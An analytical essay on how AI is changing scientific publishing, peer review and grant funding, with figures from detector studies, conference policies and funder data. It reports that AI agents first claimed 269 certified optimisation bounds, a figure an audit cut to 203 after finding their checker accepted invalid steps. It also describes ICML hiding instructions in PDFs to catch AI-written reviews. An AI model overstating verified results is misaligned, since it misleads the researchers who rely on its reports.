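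The same experiment included a small test of how much a reader can learn from the text alone. At a journal the agents had founded, referees who worked only from the text flagged 11 of 16 flawed drafts and 10 of the 16 corrected versions.

Journals could make this worse without changing anything. In Bichler and Gopal's model, authors divide their effort between substance and presentation, and a journal encourages substance only if its referees don't reward presentation too much. If an hour on substance raises the chance of acceptance by two percentage points and an hour on polish raises it by one, a sensible author works on substance. If AI then makes polishing five times as productive, an hour on polish raises the chance by five points, and the author polishes instead, even though the referees' tastes haven't changed. Bichler and Gopal therefore suggest review forms that make referees judge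 the contribution separately from its presentation. The incentive to polish might also fade once every paper is as polished as it can be.

Authors may not know whether their own papers are sound. For the run they reported in September 2026, Gusev and Bernal Neira used two Claude and two ChatGPT subscriptions, which cost $800 a month in total. At pay-per-use prices, the first four weeks would have cost more than $15,000. The agents produced material for 45 potential papers in optimisation and physical science. Twenty-two of these were complete drafts, 9 shared a single long summary and 14 existed only as notes. The agents also proposed 8 programmes of laboratory experiments in catalysis, which nobody has carried out.

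Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that checking these 53 items at three working days each would take about 160 working days, or more than seven months of one person's time. They consider three days a short time to check a paper-length draft. If a day of expert time costs $500, checking an item costs $1,500, while producing it costs under $300 even at the pay-per-use price.

Two people released the work before they had finished checking it. They had found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, and a computer had verified some of the proofs. They judge most of the work to be solid research of ordinary importance, though they say this rests on their own reading and not on any measurement. They may well be right, but they can't establish it having read only part of the material.

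One example shows why an early draft needs checking. The agents built software to certify lower bounds for a standard collection of 289 optimisation problems, and first reported success on 269. Other agents later audited the work and found that the certificate checker had accepted steps it should have rejected. After repairs and a new round of computation, the number fell to 203. The audit didn't show that any of the original bounds was false, but a referee who saw only the first version would have seen 66 more results reported as certified than the agents could eventually support.

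Gusev and Bernal Neira said that they hadn't reviewed everything. If they had submitted the 22 drafts under their own names without saying so, the drafts would have looked the same.

### What detectors can and can't detect

An obvious response is to identify AI-written papers automatically. Kusumegi and colleagues did this by comparing word frequencies. The detector Pangram instead uses a neural network trained on examples of human and AI writing. It divides a long text into windows of about 400 words, scores each one and averages the results. Its makers trained it to avoid false positives (human texts labeled as AI) more strongly than false negatives (AI texts labeled as human).

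The best detectors are very accurate on unedited text. Gartenberg and colleagues cite an independent evaluation in which Pangram wrongly flagged fewer than one human text in 1,000 and missed between about 0.5% and 4% of AI texts. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero each correctly classified all 200 human texts and all 200 AI texts. But Springer Nature received 3.1 million submissions in 2025, according to Achim, so a detector that wrongly flagged one human text in 1,000 could still mislabel up to about 3,100 of them.

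Most scientists who use AI edit its prose or have it edit theirs, and this is much harder to classify. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested both detectors on 642 published abstracts and on versions that a language model had rewritten:

| Text | Pangram flagged | GPTZero flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts from 2013–15 | 0% | 0% |
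| Abstracts that AI had polished | 64–80% | 38–49% |
| New abstracts that AI wrote from the article | 97% | 84–85% |
| AI versions after a "humaniser" had reworded them | 2–3% | 4% |

Someone who openly polishes their own abstract with AI is far more likely to trigger a detector than someone who has AI write the whole abstract and then runs it through a humaniser, a program that rewords AI text to fool detectors. However, the polishing prompt was to improve the prose and make it sound more human, which goes well beyond correcting grammar.

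False positive rates also depend on what counts as a detection. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested both detectors on college application material from before ChatGPT. The detectors labeled very few of these essays "AI", but the error rates were much higher when the study also counted "mixed" labels as detections.

Pangram flagged 2% of original chemistry abstracts from 2023 to 2025 and 27% of those in theology. Karr and colleagues warn that detectors may be reacting to long academic words. But neither detector flagged any of the 74 theology abstracts from 2013 to 2015, when theologians presumably used long words too, so many of the recent flags probably reflect real AI use.

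Detectors are therefore reasonably good at following trends across thousands of papers, which is how Gartenberg and colleagues used them, but they are much less suitable for judging a particular author, and they can't show who had an idea. A detector may flag Brandt's paper if she works out a mechanism herself and asks Claude to tidy her English, while a rival who gets a mechanism from Claude and describes it in their own words will probably pass. Gartenberg and colleagues' article scored only 8.8%, which Pangram classed as fully human, even though AI had helped write their analysis code and outline part of the text.

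Better detectors wouldn't solve this. Researchers have proposed watermarks, statistical patterns that a language model would leave in its choice of words, but Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that rewording removes them. A watermark would also show only that a model chose the words, while scientists get credit for the theorem or measurement the words describe.

Karr and colleagues recommend looking at drafts, revision histories and the author's own explanation of the work. Drafts may soon be weak evidence, since an agent could presumably produce a believable series. An in-person explanation is harder to delegate and can show that Brandt understands the mechanism, but she could have learned it from Claude the week before.

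## Peer review when there are more papers than reviewers can read

Two or three people in Brandt's field still have to read her paper, whatever Claude contributed to it, and some fields are running out of reviewers. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that submissions to the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), whose workshop accepted the AI Scientist's paper, has grown even faster. It received about 12,000 submissions for 2025, 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027, according to *Explaining the New Policies*, a document from STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science.

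ICLR papers have recently had about four reviews each. At four hours a review, 60,000 papers would take 960,000 hours, or roughly 500 years of full-time work. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, points out that graduate students, postdocs and junior professors do much of this unpaid work. Another large AI conference, AAAI, tripled its committee to 28,000 people to handle nearly 29,000 submissions in 2026, which it can't do every year.

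### What referees are for

A referee's most obvious job is to check whether a paper is correct. Ma argues that this is often the most laborious part of reviewing, because authors turn a network of claims, evidence and assumptions into prose, and each referee has to reconstruct the network before checking it. Ma wants authors to publish the network too, as a "blueprint" that people or machines could check one link at a time. Referees miss a lot at present. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had planted.

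Referees also judge whether a result matters, which even perfect automated proof-checking would not settle. ICLR calls this judgement "entirely subjective" and says that research communities are defined by their collective taste. Nobody can read 60,000 papers, so researchers need some way to decide which ones deserve attention, and hiring committees and journalists also rely on the referees' judgement.

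A good referee report also improves the paper, and AI can already provide some of that help before submission. Google offers authors at several conferences private comments from its Paper Assistant Tool. Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2026), in *Making Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters*, report on a survey of ICML authors who used it. Among those with theoretical results, 35% said the tool had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix. Among those with experimental results, 31% said it had prompted them to run new experiments. Satisfied users may have been more likely to answer, but few authors would do extra work they thought unnecessary.

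The last job of peer review, deterring weak submissions, is easy to overlook because it happens before a referee sees anything. Authors who expect a careful reading hold back papers that would probably fail it. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe the author's own check as the first look and peer review as the second. Authors who produce more papers than they can read can't check them all before submitting them.

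*Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, 2026) lists 20 submissions to ICLR 2027 with placeholders or admittedly hypothetical results. One contains a note that all its values are simulated and "should be replaced by actual experimental outputs". Shah cautions that such statements don't establish whether AI was involved or whether anyone meant to deceive. Twenty papers out of 60,000 is a tiny share, but the list includes only papers whose authors left such text in.

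### How bad reviewing attracts weak papers

Suppose a conference receives 1,000 papers, of which 300 are sound, and its referees judge 80% of each kind correctly. Then AI brings in another 1,000 papers, of which only 50 are sound.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Sound papers accepted | 240 | 280 |
| Unsound papers accepted | 140 | 330 |
| Share of accepted papers that are sound | 63% | 46% |
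| Reviews, at three per paper | 3,000 | 6,000 |

The referees are as accurate as before, but they mistakenly accept more bad papers because many more are submitted. For 63% of accepted papers to be sound again, referees would have to judge 89% of papers correctly while reading twice as many. If the extra work made them careless and their accuracy fell to 70%, only 33% of accepted papers would be sound.

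Careful authors are also worse off if the conference has room for only the original 380 papers. If it chose them at random from the 610 that passed review, a sound paper's chance of acceptance would fall from 80% to about 50%.

This example treats the extra thousand papers as a one-off. Bergstrom and Gross (2026), in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, published in *PLOS Biology*, explain why they might attract more. In their model, every paper has a true quality that nobody observes directly. The author has a rough impression of it, and the referees' score is another rough impression. An elite journal has room for a fixed share of all papers and takes those with the highest scores. Publication there is worth *v* to the author, and submitting costs *c*, which includes the delay in publishing somewhere less selective. An author submits if

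a × v > c

where *a* is the chance of acceptance. If publication is worth five times the cost of trying, authors submit whenever their chance is better than 20%.

Accurate refereeing discourages authors from submitting weak papers, because those papers have almost no chance of acceptance. As refereeing becomes less accurate, their chances improve and more authors submit them. Editors then have to ask their best referees for more reviews or turn to worse referees. Reviews become less accurate, which attracts still more weak papers. In the model this cycle eventually stabilizes, but even a temporary surge in submissions can leave reviewing worse for some time afterwards.

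Bergstrom and Gross didn't model AI-written papers, but their results depend on *v* and *c* only through their ratio, so making submission less burdensome has the same effect as making publication more valuable. If AI halved *c*, authors would submit whenever their chance of acceptance was better than 10%. AI probably wouldn't halve *c*, since it can reformat a rejected paper in seconds but can't shorten the wait for a decision.

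The model also takes the quality of papers as given, but real authors decide how much work to put into them. Bergstrom and Gross explored the model with numerical examples and didn't fit it to any journal's records, so it's better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

In one extreme version, authors know exactly how good their papers are and can try an unlimited number of equally good journals. Only those with the best papers submit, and they resubmit until a journal accepts their work. An author with a 20% chance each time needs five attempts on average. The rejections affect what gets published only by discouraging everyone else from submitting. This is an odd picture of peer review, but it shows how much of the selection authors could do themselves if submitting a weak paper were reliably a waste of time.

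Editors can save referees' time by rejecting more papers without sending them out for review. In the model, this benefits authors, readers and referees when a journal has its own pool of referees. But journals usually share referees, so an editor who sends out a doubtful paper benefits from the reports while leaving other journals with less of the referees' time. Each editor therefore tends to send out too many papers.

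Bergstrom and Gross consider several other remedies, most of which have drawbacks. Submission fees would discourage weak papers, but they would also discourage authors without rich institutions. Paying referees has sped up reviewing in small experiments, though it might put off people who review out of duty. Journals could also forward their reviews of a rejected paper to the next journal, so that it wouldn't have to start the review again.

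### Reviews that nobody wrote

An overloaded referee can use a chatbot to write the review. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, analysed the public reviews for ICLR 2026 and classed 21% of them (15,899) as entirely AI-generated. More than half of all the reviews showed some AI involvement. Emi works for Pangram, which sells the detector, but also tested it on reviews from 2022, and it classed no fully human review as fully AI-generated. If the AI reviews were spread at random, about one paper in five received at least two of them.

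The AI reviews also gave papers higher scores, averaging 4.4 compared with 4.1 for human reviews, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). Emi infers that referees were letting AI judge the papers, since using it only to polish a review shouldn't change the score. That is plausible, but hurried referees might be both more generous and more likely to use AI.

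ICML 2026 offers better evidence because it assigned some of its rules at random. Its conservative policy banned AI at every stage of reviewing. Its permissive policy let referees use AI to understand a paper and polish their reviews, but not to identify the paper's strengths and weaknesses or draft the review. In *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025) explain that past referees were too divided for a single rule. In a small survey of them, about 40% strongly preferred a ban and about 30% strongly preferred allowing AI. When the conference asked its 2026 referees, only 16% preferred the ban, and half were happy with either policy.

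Authors could insist on the ban, and did so for 29% of papers. The organisers moved a random tenth of the other 16,877 papers to the ban, which allowed Kim and colleagues to compare the two policies. ICML accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of those under the permissive policy. Their average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a six-point scale. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer, and the senior researchers overseeing the reviews rated them very slightly higher. A second comparison randomised the referees instead and found no difference in scores or rated quality across 940 papers that had reviews from both groups.

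The experiment can't rule out that AI affects reviewing, because it compared two rules and many referees didn't follow theirs. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of those under the ban admitted to using AI. Pangram classed about 59% of reviews as human-written on papers moved to the ban, compared with 37% under the permissive policy. The rule therefore changed how roughly one review in five was written, so any effect of AI on a single review would appear in the averages at about a fifth of its size. If AI made referees a tenth of a point more generous, the experiment would probably not have detected it.

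The permissive rule was hard to follow too, and 36.5% of referees under it reported a use that it forbade. This isn't very surprising, because a referee may ask a chatbot to explain a proof and learn that the proof has a gap. The referee then has to write the review without using that knowledge.

ICML enforced the ban by hiding instructions in each PDF that told an AI system to include two particular phrases in its review, chosen from about 170,000. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (ICML, 2026) reports that this method caught 506 referees. Of these, 398 were reviewing as a condition of submitting their own work, and ICML rejected 497 of their papers. The method almost never flags an innocent referee. But it flagged only about 1.5% of reviews under the ban, since it catches only people who upload the file and leave the phrases in. The rejections also penalised co-authors for something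 a colleague had done.

AI may be more useful for commenting on referees' reviews than for writing the reviews itself. Kim and colleagues cite a randomised study of over 20,000 reviews at ICLR 2025, in which 27% of the referees who received automated feedback revised their reviews. Blinded judges found the revised reviews more informative.

### Could AI replace the referee?

Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *AI as a peer reviewer*, compared AI and human reviews of 40 manuscripts submitted to a cardiology journal, which had accepted half of them. Two investigators rewrote all the reviews in the same format so that the editors who scored them wouldn't know which were which. The AI reviews scored 13.2 out of 14 on average and the human ones 11.4. Each AI review took two to six minutes, while the human ones had taken a median of 17 days to arrive.

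The more important test was whether the recommendations matched the journal's final decisions. The AI reviews matched for 27 of the 40 papers (67.5%), and the majority of human referees matched for 23 of the 32 papers on which they weren't tied (72%). Zancanaro and colleagues conclude that AI is "non-inferior", but with so few papers, the true difference could plausibly be as large as 25 percentage points in the humans' favour or 17 in the AI's.

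The comparison also gave each side an unfair advantage. The editors had read the human reviews before deciding, so the human referees had influenced the decisions they were supposed to predict. All 40 papers have since been published somewhere, and the AI systems worked in a "deep research" mode that can search the web, so they might have found the published versions. Neither group was very good at identifying the rejected papers. The AI systems recommended rejection for 60% of them, and majorities of the human referees did so for 56%.

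AI and human reviews agreed with each other 87% of the time, much more often than either agreed with the journal. Referees can therefore agree without being right. This matters if an editor plans to replace three human referees with three AI systems.

Three opinions are worth three only if their errors are independent. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of *r*, the panel is worth about

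n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges. With no correlation, nine judges are worth nine. If they all make exactly the same mistakes, they are worth one.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven companies. The models had to decide, for example, whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between pairs of models was 0.391, so the nine were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent judges. Adding more models with the same correlation would not raise this above about 2.6. The majority vote of all nine was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, compared with less than one expected if their errors had been independent.

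A second study, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), found that ten models provided only as much evidence as about 3.5 independent ones, and that using models from different families didn't remove the problem. Neither study tested models on scientific papers, and Kohli's panel included models as old as GPT-4o. Newer models surely make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes could be just as correlated. Castellacci and colleagues cite correlations above 0.8 for chemistry and physics. If those applied to reviewing, nine AI referees would provide about as much evidence as 1.2 independent ones.

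This also weakens AI review of papers that AI has already checked. Suppose Brandt runs her draft through a model and fixes every error it finds. The remaining errors are ones the model missed, and a referee who uses a similar model will probably miss them too.

### Rationing the referees

Conferences can't produce experienced referees on demand, so several have limited what people may submit for 2027:

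| | ICLR | STOC | AISTATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers per author | 20 | 5 | 12 |
| Limit for newcomers | One paper without a qualified reviewer among its authors | Same as for others | Three papers for an author with none accepted at four leading conferences |
| Authors' names during review | Hidden | Public | Hidden |

ICLR's limit of 20 papers affects almost nobody, because fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded it the year before. The newcomer limit matters more, because about 20% of submissions to ICLR 2026 had no author reviewing for the conference and so added to the reviewing workload without sharing it. ICLR desk-rejected a quarter of these submissions and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the committee.

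ICLR acknowledges that half the usual rate still leaves plenty of good papers. Brandt would count as a newcomer there however many biology papers she had published. She could get round the limit by adding a qualified machine-learning researcher as a co-author, and ICLR admits that the rule encourages people to hand out authorship this way. The rule also saves little reading. Only about 40% of the papers without a reviewer came from authors who had submitted several, so it would have removed less than 8% of the previous year's submissions, too few to offset a threefold increase.

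STOC asks more of authors, who must put their names on their submissions, let the organisers post them publicly, and record a talk of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author appears on camera. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, referees don't have to watch the talk but may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

The video signals quality, as prose used to, because an author who understands the proof needs far less preparation to make one. STOC doesn't mind if the author learned the proof from an AI system, because it wants speakers who can answer questions. The rule is harder on people who understand their work but present it badly, perhaps because they are nervous or speak little English, though STOC lets authors request exceptions.

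Referees can give public submissions to an AI system without leaking anything confidential. Named submissions make it easier to find referees without conflicts of interest, but a famous name could also impress referees and strengthen the Matthew effect.

Even with these rules, STOC's public list contains 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years. The committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more without the new rules, so it's hard to tell how many papers the rules deterred. The committee had 99 members when it wrote them. If three members handled each paper, each member would have about 50.

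FOCS, the other leading conference in the field, hasn't yet chosen its rules for 2027. In *FOCS community survey*, Rabani, Canetti and Servedio ask researchers which of the conference's traditional goals should remain a priority. Answers are due by 4 January.

AAAI saves effort by reviewing papers in two stages. In the first stage for its 2027 conference, it gives each paper three reviewers and rejects papers with sufficiently negative reviews before their authors can reply. If each reviewer independently misjudges a sound paper 20% of the time, about one sound paper in ten will have at least two mistaken reviews. Some authors could have corrected the mistake with a one-paragraph reply.

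### Machines for correctness, people for importance

The *Senior Area Chair (SAC) Guidelines* for AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, describe an AI review of every 2027 submission that looks only for factual problems, such as gaps in proofs or text that doesn't match the tables. It gives no score and doesn't assess novelty or significance. Human referees write their own reviews before they see the AI review, and by then the authors have had a chance to respond.

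The order is sensible because it stops the AI system's mistakes from spreading to the human reviews. It adds little work for referees, though authors have to spend time answering false alarms. Decisions are due in January 2027, so nobody knows yet how many real errors the system found.

AISTATS has cruder submission limits. If an author is still over the limit at the deadline, the conference rejects the excess papers at random, so someone with 14 papers could lose their best two.

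In *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, Feige (2026) instead proposes sorting papers by how much AI contributed. Up to four tracks would cover papers with no AI, minor help from AI, AI as the equivalent of a co-author, and AI as the main contributor. Each track would accept its best papers. Referees could always use AI for factual checks in the last track, but normally could not use it at all in the first.

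A separate no-AI track would protect people who can't or don't want to use AI, including students who are still learning to prove things for themselves. It wouldn't reduce the number of submissions, however, and someone would have to decide how many places each track gets. It also depends on authors' honesty. If the no-AI track were easier to get into, some authors would falsely claim that they hadn't used AI.

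Random audits could save much more reading. In the earlier example, giving each of 2,000 papers three four-hour reviews takes 24,000 hours. If the conference instead gave most of them only a quick look, but picked 100 at random and spent 40 hours on each, rerunning the code and checking every proof, the audits would take 4,000 hours.

An author would then face a one-in-20 chance of an audit. If auditors catch 80% of the unsound papers they audit, an unsound paper has a 4% chance of being caught. The penalty would therefore have to outweigh more than 25 acceptances to deter someone whose papers cost almost nothing to produce. A ban of several years might be that bad for an established researcher, but it would hardly deter a paper mill that can invent a new author. Auditors would also have to distinguish honest mistakes from negligence, which is difficult when the penalty is so severe.

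Even without penalties, a conference could use audits to measure how well its referees are doing. It could estimate the share of sound papers among the 610 accepted in the example to within about ten percentage points by auditing 100 of them.

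## Research grants and the rise in applications

Grant panels are short of reviewers too, and they have a fixed budget. A conference can, up to a point, accept more papers when more good ones arrive, but an agency with money for 100 grants can fund only 100 projects. If Brandt's rivals all write better applications, she has to improve hers just to keep the same chance of funding.

### A contest in which nobody needs the entries

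Economists call this kind of competition a contest. Everyone who enters puts in effort, but only the winners get a prize. A funder has no use for the proposals once it has chosen among them, whereas a company that holds a programming contest can use the winning program. *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2019) cites a survey of leading US universities in which academics spent 19% of their available research time preparing proposals.

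In their model, each researcher has an idea of scientific value *v* and decides how strong a proposal to write. A proposal of strength *x* costs *c(v, x)*, measured in the research its author could have done instead. The author gets back a fraction *k* of that cost, because writing a proposal sharpens the idea. Winning also brings private benefits *v₀*, such as promotion. The researcher chooses the *x* that maximises

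(v₀ + v) × η(x) − (1 − k) × c(v, x)

where *η(x)* is the chance that a proposal of strength *x* wins. The contest picks out good ideas because a strong proposal takes less work when the idea behind it is good.

Suppose ten researchers have ideas worth 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1 month of scientific progress. For simplicity, assume that everyone needs the same time to write an equally good proposal, that the writing has no value of its own, and that the panel ranks proposals perfectly. If there are five grants, the researcher with the sixth-best idea would spend up to 5 months to win one, so each of the top five has to spend about 5 months to stay ahead. The funded ideas are worth 40 months and their proposals take 25, so science gains 15 months, or 3 per grant. If there is only one grant, the winner has an idea worth 10 months but must spend 9 to beat the runner-up, so science gains 1 month.

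Private benefits make this worse. If the grant also brings a promotion worth 2 months to whoever wins, the runner-up would spend up to 11 months applying, so the winner has to spend 11 months too. The funder then causes the loss of more progress (11 months) than it funds (10 months).

Gross and Bergstrom prove more generally that as the share of proposals that win falls towards zero, the effort wasted on a grant approaches the value of the research it pays for. Real panels are less accurate than the one in the example, which reduces the waste because applicants have less reason to keep polishing when the panel can't tell the difference. The model leaves out the work of reviewing, and Gross and Bergstrom chose its numbers for illustration, not from data. But its prediction that effort depends on the value and number of grants, regardless of the application form, fits what happened in Australia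 in 2014. The main medical funder halved the length of its form, and researchers spent more time on their applications than before.

AI might likewise fail to save applicants time. In the model, if AI makes every proposal twice as easy to write, applicants write stronger proposals and spend as much effort as before. They would save time only once extra polish stopped helping, and by then proposals would be a poor signal of quality.

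Researchers can also apply more often. *Peer Review, Program Officers and Science Funding* describes a "Scientist's Dilemma" in which each scientist does best by submitting as many proposals as possible, but all would save time and might have the same chance of a grant if they agreed to submit fewer.

### Twelve funders since ChatGPT

The Research on Research Institute (RoRI), which works with funders to study how they allocate money, collected figures on hundreds of thousands of applications to 12 funders. According to RoRI's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?*, applications rose by 17% between 2022 and 2024, and by 57% between 2022 and 2025. Most of the increase came between 2024 and 2025, when applications must have grown by about 34%. Growth ranged from 14% for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships,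 which pay for early-career researchers to work abroad or change institutions.

James Wilsdon, RoRI's director, thinks AI probably explains a significant part of the rise in applications. But he and his co-author Geraint Rees write that it is "not yet possible to pinpoint exactly" how AI affected the numbers, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026). Their analysis has no comparison group of applicants without AI. Applicants to the British Academy could use the same chatbots as everyone else, so something besides AI must explain why demand grew ten times as fast for one fellowship as for another.

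Applications to the European Research Council (ERC) show how hard it is to separate the causes of the rise. Its latest Starting Grant competition for early-career researchers drew 7,710 applications, 60% more than the one before, and Research POP's *ERC Starting Grant Applications Rise by 60%* (2026) puts the likely success rate at 4.8%, down from 8.8%. However, the ERC had just opened the competition to people up to ten years past their doctorate, whereas applicants previously had to be two to seven years past it. Daily Baltic's *ERC starter grant success rate set to fall below 5%* (2026) adds that the number of grants fell from 421 to 373. With 421 grants the success rate would have been 5.5%, so the increase in applications explains most of the fall, but nobody has published how many came from newly eligible people. Applications for the ERC's mid-career grants fell slightly in 2026, according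 to The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit* (2026).

A shortage of money can also increase applications, because researchers who are turned down tend to apply again. *Academy Update* (2026), an American policy newsletter, cites an analysis finding that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of biomedical research, made nearly 12% fewer awards in the 2026 fiscal year than in the year before President Trump took office.

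Proposal scores are probably better evidence of AI's influence than the number of applications. Martin Bulla and Peter Mikula found in *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery* that only about 5% of Marie Curie proposals now fall below the quality threshold, compared with about 20% in earlier years. Munger points out in *Jubilee for Dysfunctional Institutions* that the scores followed a very steady trend from 2018 to 2024 and then jumped in 2025. A bad job market could lead more people to apply, but it wouldn't obviously improve their proposals all at once. The market may also have drawn in stronger applicants, though, or reviewers may have become more generous.

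### What 285 more applications cost

Suppose a funder with 100 grants used to get 500 applications and now gets 785, a rise of 57%, which is the average in RoRI's analysis. Three reviewers each spend half a day on every application, and an application took 20 days to write before AI.

| | Before AI | AI halves writing time | Applicants spend the saved time on polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 20% | 12.7% | 12.7% |
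| Writing, in person-days | 10,000 | 7,850 | 15,700 |
| Reviewing, in person-days | 750 | 1,180 | 1,180 |
| Total per grant | 108 | 90 | 169 |

If AI halves the time it takes to write an application, the system needs less labour in total, even with 57% more applications. But the savings go to applicants, while reviewers have to spend another 430 days. Reviewing is a small part of the total, but it needs experts, who often do it for little or no pay. In the last column, which is closer to what the contest model predicts, everyone is worse off.

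NIH has responded to the rise in applications by discussing fewer of them. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reports a record of 33,640 applications in one review round, which NIH expects to exceed substantially in the round for January 2027. Most panels will discuss only 30–35% of their applications, down from about half. NIH first made this change to clear a backlog after a lapse in government funding in 2025, and has kept it because of the number of applications. Every applicant still gets three written critiques, and applications in the middle third can receive funding without discussion. But NIH has cut its summary of the panel's discussion from paragraphs to one sentence on how far the members agreed and a short list of the main reasons for the score, which may give applicants less help with their next attempt.

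### Closer to last year's winners

Studies of grant writing usually cover only funded proposals, because funders keep rejected ones confidential. For *The Rise of Large Language Models*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) obtained about 5,700 proposals, including rejected ones, from two large American research universities. They combined these with abstracts from 131,000 awards from NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most other sciences. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in August 2026.

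They estimated AI use from word frequencies, as Kusumegi and colleagues did for preprints. They compared abstracts of grants that began in 2021 with GPT-3.5's rewrites of them, then used the differences to estimate what fraction of the sentences in a later abstract a model had modified. This fraction rose sharply from 2023. Applicants split into two groups, one whose abstracts showed almost no AI use and one whose abstracts clustered around 10–15%.

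They also measured how distinctive each proposal was. A language model converted every abstract into a list of numbers representing its content, and Qian and colleagues calculated its average distance from everything the same agency had funded the year before. All their main comparisons were between proposals by the same researcher, so they don't simply reflect differences between people who like AI and people who don't. These are the differences between a proposal at the 75th percentile of AI use and one at the 25th:

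| | NIH | NSF |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness of funded projects | About 4 percentile points lower | About 5 percentile points lower |
| Chance of funding | About 4 percentage points higher | No significant difference |
| Papers from the grant so far | About 5% more | No significant difference |
| Highly cited papers | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The proposals seem to have become more conventional in substance, not just more alike in wording. The researchers measured the distinctiveness of the 2021 abstracts again after GPT-3.5 had rewritten them, and it had hardly changed.

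That doesn't mean AI made them so. A researcher might write a bold proposal by hand because it takes careful explaining, and let a chatbot write up the safe one that continues last year's work. NIH might then have funded the safe one because it was safe. Qian and colleagues describe their findings as correlations. They also sampled only two universities, with so few NSF proposals (about 1,600) that they could easily have missed a four-point difference there. The results on papers come from many more awards, but cover only the first year or two of each grant.

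It isn't clear why the agencies differ. Differences remained when the researchers compared only biomedical grants, so the mix of subjects can't be the whole explanation. They speculate that NIH's reviewers give more weight to preliminary data and projects that will reliably produce papers, and that AI is good at tailoring proposals to those preferences. NSF's grants also lead to software, instruments and training, which aren't included in a count of papers.

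Favoring reliable projects has drawbacks even without AI. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, imagine one researcher who wants to study how AI news systems serve a language with few speakers, and another who wants to study a popular English-language system. The second researcher already has data and preliminary results. If a panel always picks the more feasible project, it will never fund the first researcher, and the data that would make the first project feasible will never be collected.

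The four-point advantage at NIH can't last if every applicant uses AI, because one applicant's better chance comes at the expense of the others. The loss of variety could persist, and if it did, it would matter more than the advantage.

### Limits on who may apply

Since September 2025 NIH has accepted no more than six applications a year from any researcher. Ohio State University's *National Institutes of Health policy update* explains that NIH also won't treat an application "substantially developed by AI" as the applicant's original work, and may reject it as non-compliant.

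The cap is a reasonable response to the Scientist's Dilemma, but it still allows a large increase in applications. Someone who used to send two a year can triple that number before reaching the cap. NIH received record numbers of applications while the cap was in force, though it might have received even more without it.

NIH's rule against applications "substantially developed" by AI is harder to defend. It allows limited help, so somebody has to decide whether an abstract with 12% of its sentences modified by a model violates it. Rees argues in Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded* (2026) that bans are unenforceable because detectors produce so many false positives. NSF only encourages applicants to disclose their use of AI.

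On 16 April 2026 the ERC announced stricter rules on reapplying after a recent failure, but 13 days later it withdrew them for its main individual grants following an outcry (ERC, 2026). Critics said the rules would "discourage bold ideas", according to Times Higher Education's *ERC reverses rules for reapplications following researcher outcry* (2026). They had a point, since a researcher who could be barred from reapplying after a failure will probably submit the safer of two ideas. The older, milder rules remain, which don't restrict first-time applicants but require anyone whose proposal got a B or C at the first stage in 2026 to skip the 2027 round.

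UKRI, Britain's main public funder of research, introduced eight measures in October 2026. It will make more use of limits on applications, which usually cap how many each university can submit. Salmon (2026), in *The challenges of grant assessment reform*, warns that this moves selection to universities, some of which may be worse at it. UKRI also wants fewer, larger and longer grants for government priorities. That means fewer applications to process, but applicants will work harder to win the larger grants, and fewer of them will succeed.

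Distributed peer review looks more promising because applicants review each other's proposals, so the supply of reviewers grows with the number of applications. Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions* reports that a pilot cut the time from deadline to decision by 53% to 65%. But applicants might mark down their rivals or leave the reviewing to a chatbot.

### Drawing lots

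In a partial lottery, reviewers decide which proposals are good enough, and a random draw picks the winners from among them. If the same ten researchers compete for one grant and the best five qualify for the draw, each of the five has a one-in-five chance of winning. For those odds, the researcher with the sixth-best idea would spend only 1 month trying to qualify, so the top five spend about a month each, or 5 months in total. The winning idea is worth 8 months on average, which leaves a gain of 3 months, compared with 1 month in the ordinary contest.

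This is the same gain per grant as when the funder could afford all five, and Gross and Bergstrom prove that this holds generally. In their model, a lottery's efficiency depends on how many proposals qualify, not on how many win. However, the winning idea is worth less on average, 8 months instead of 10.

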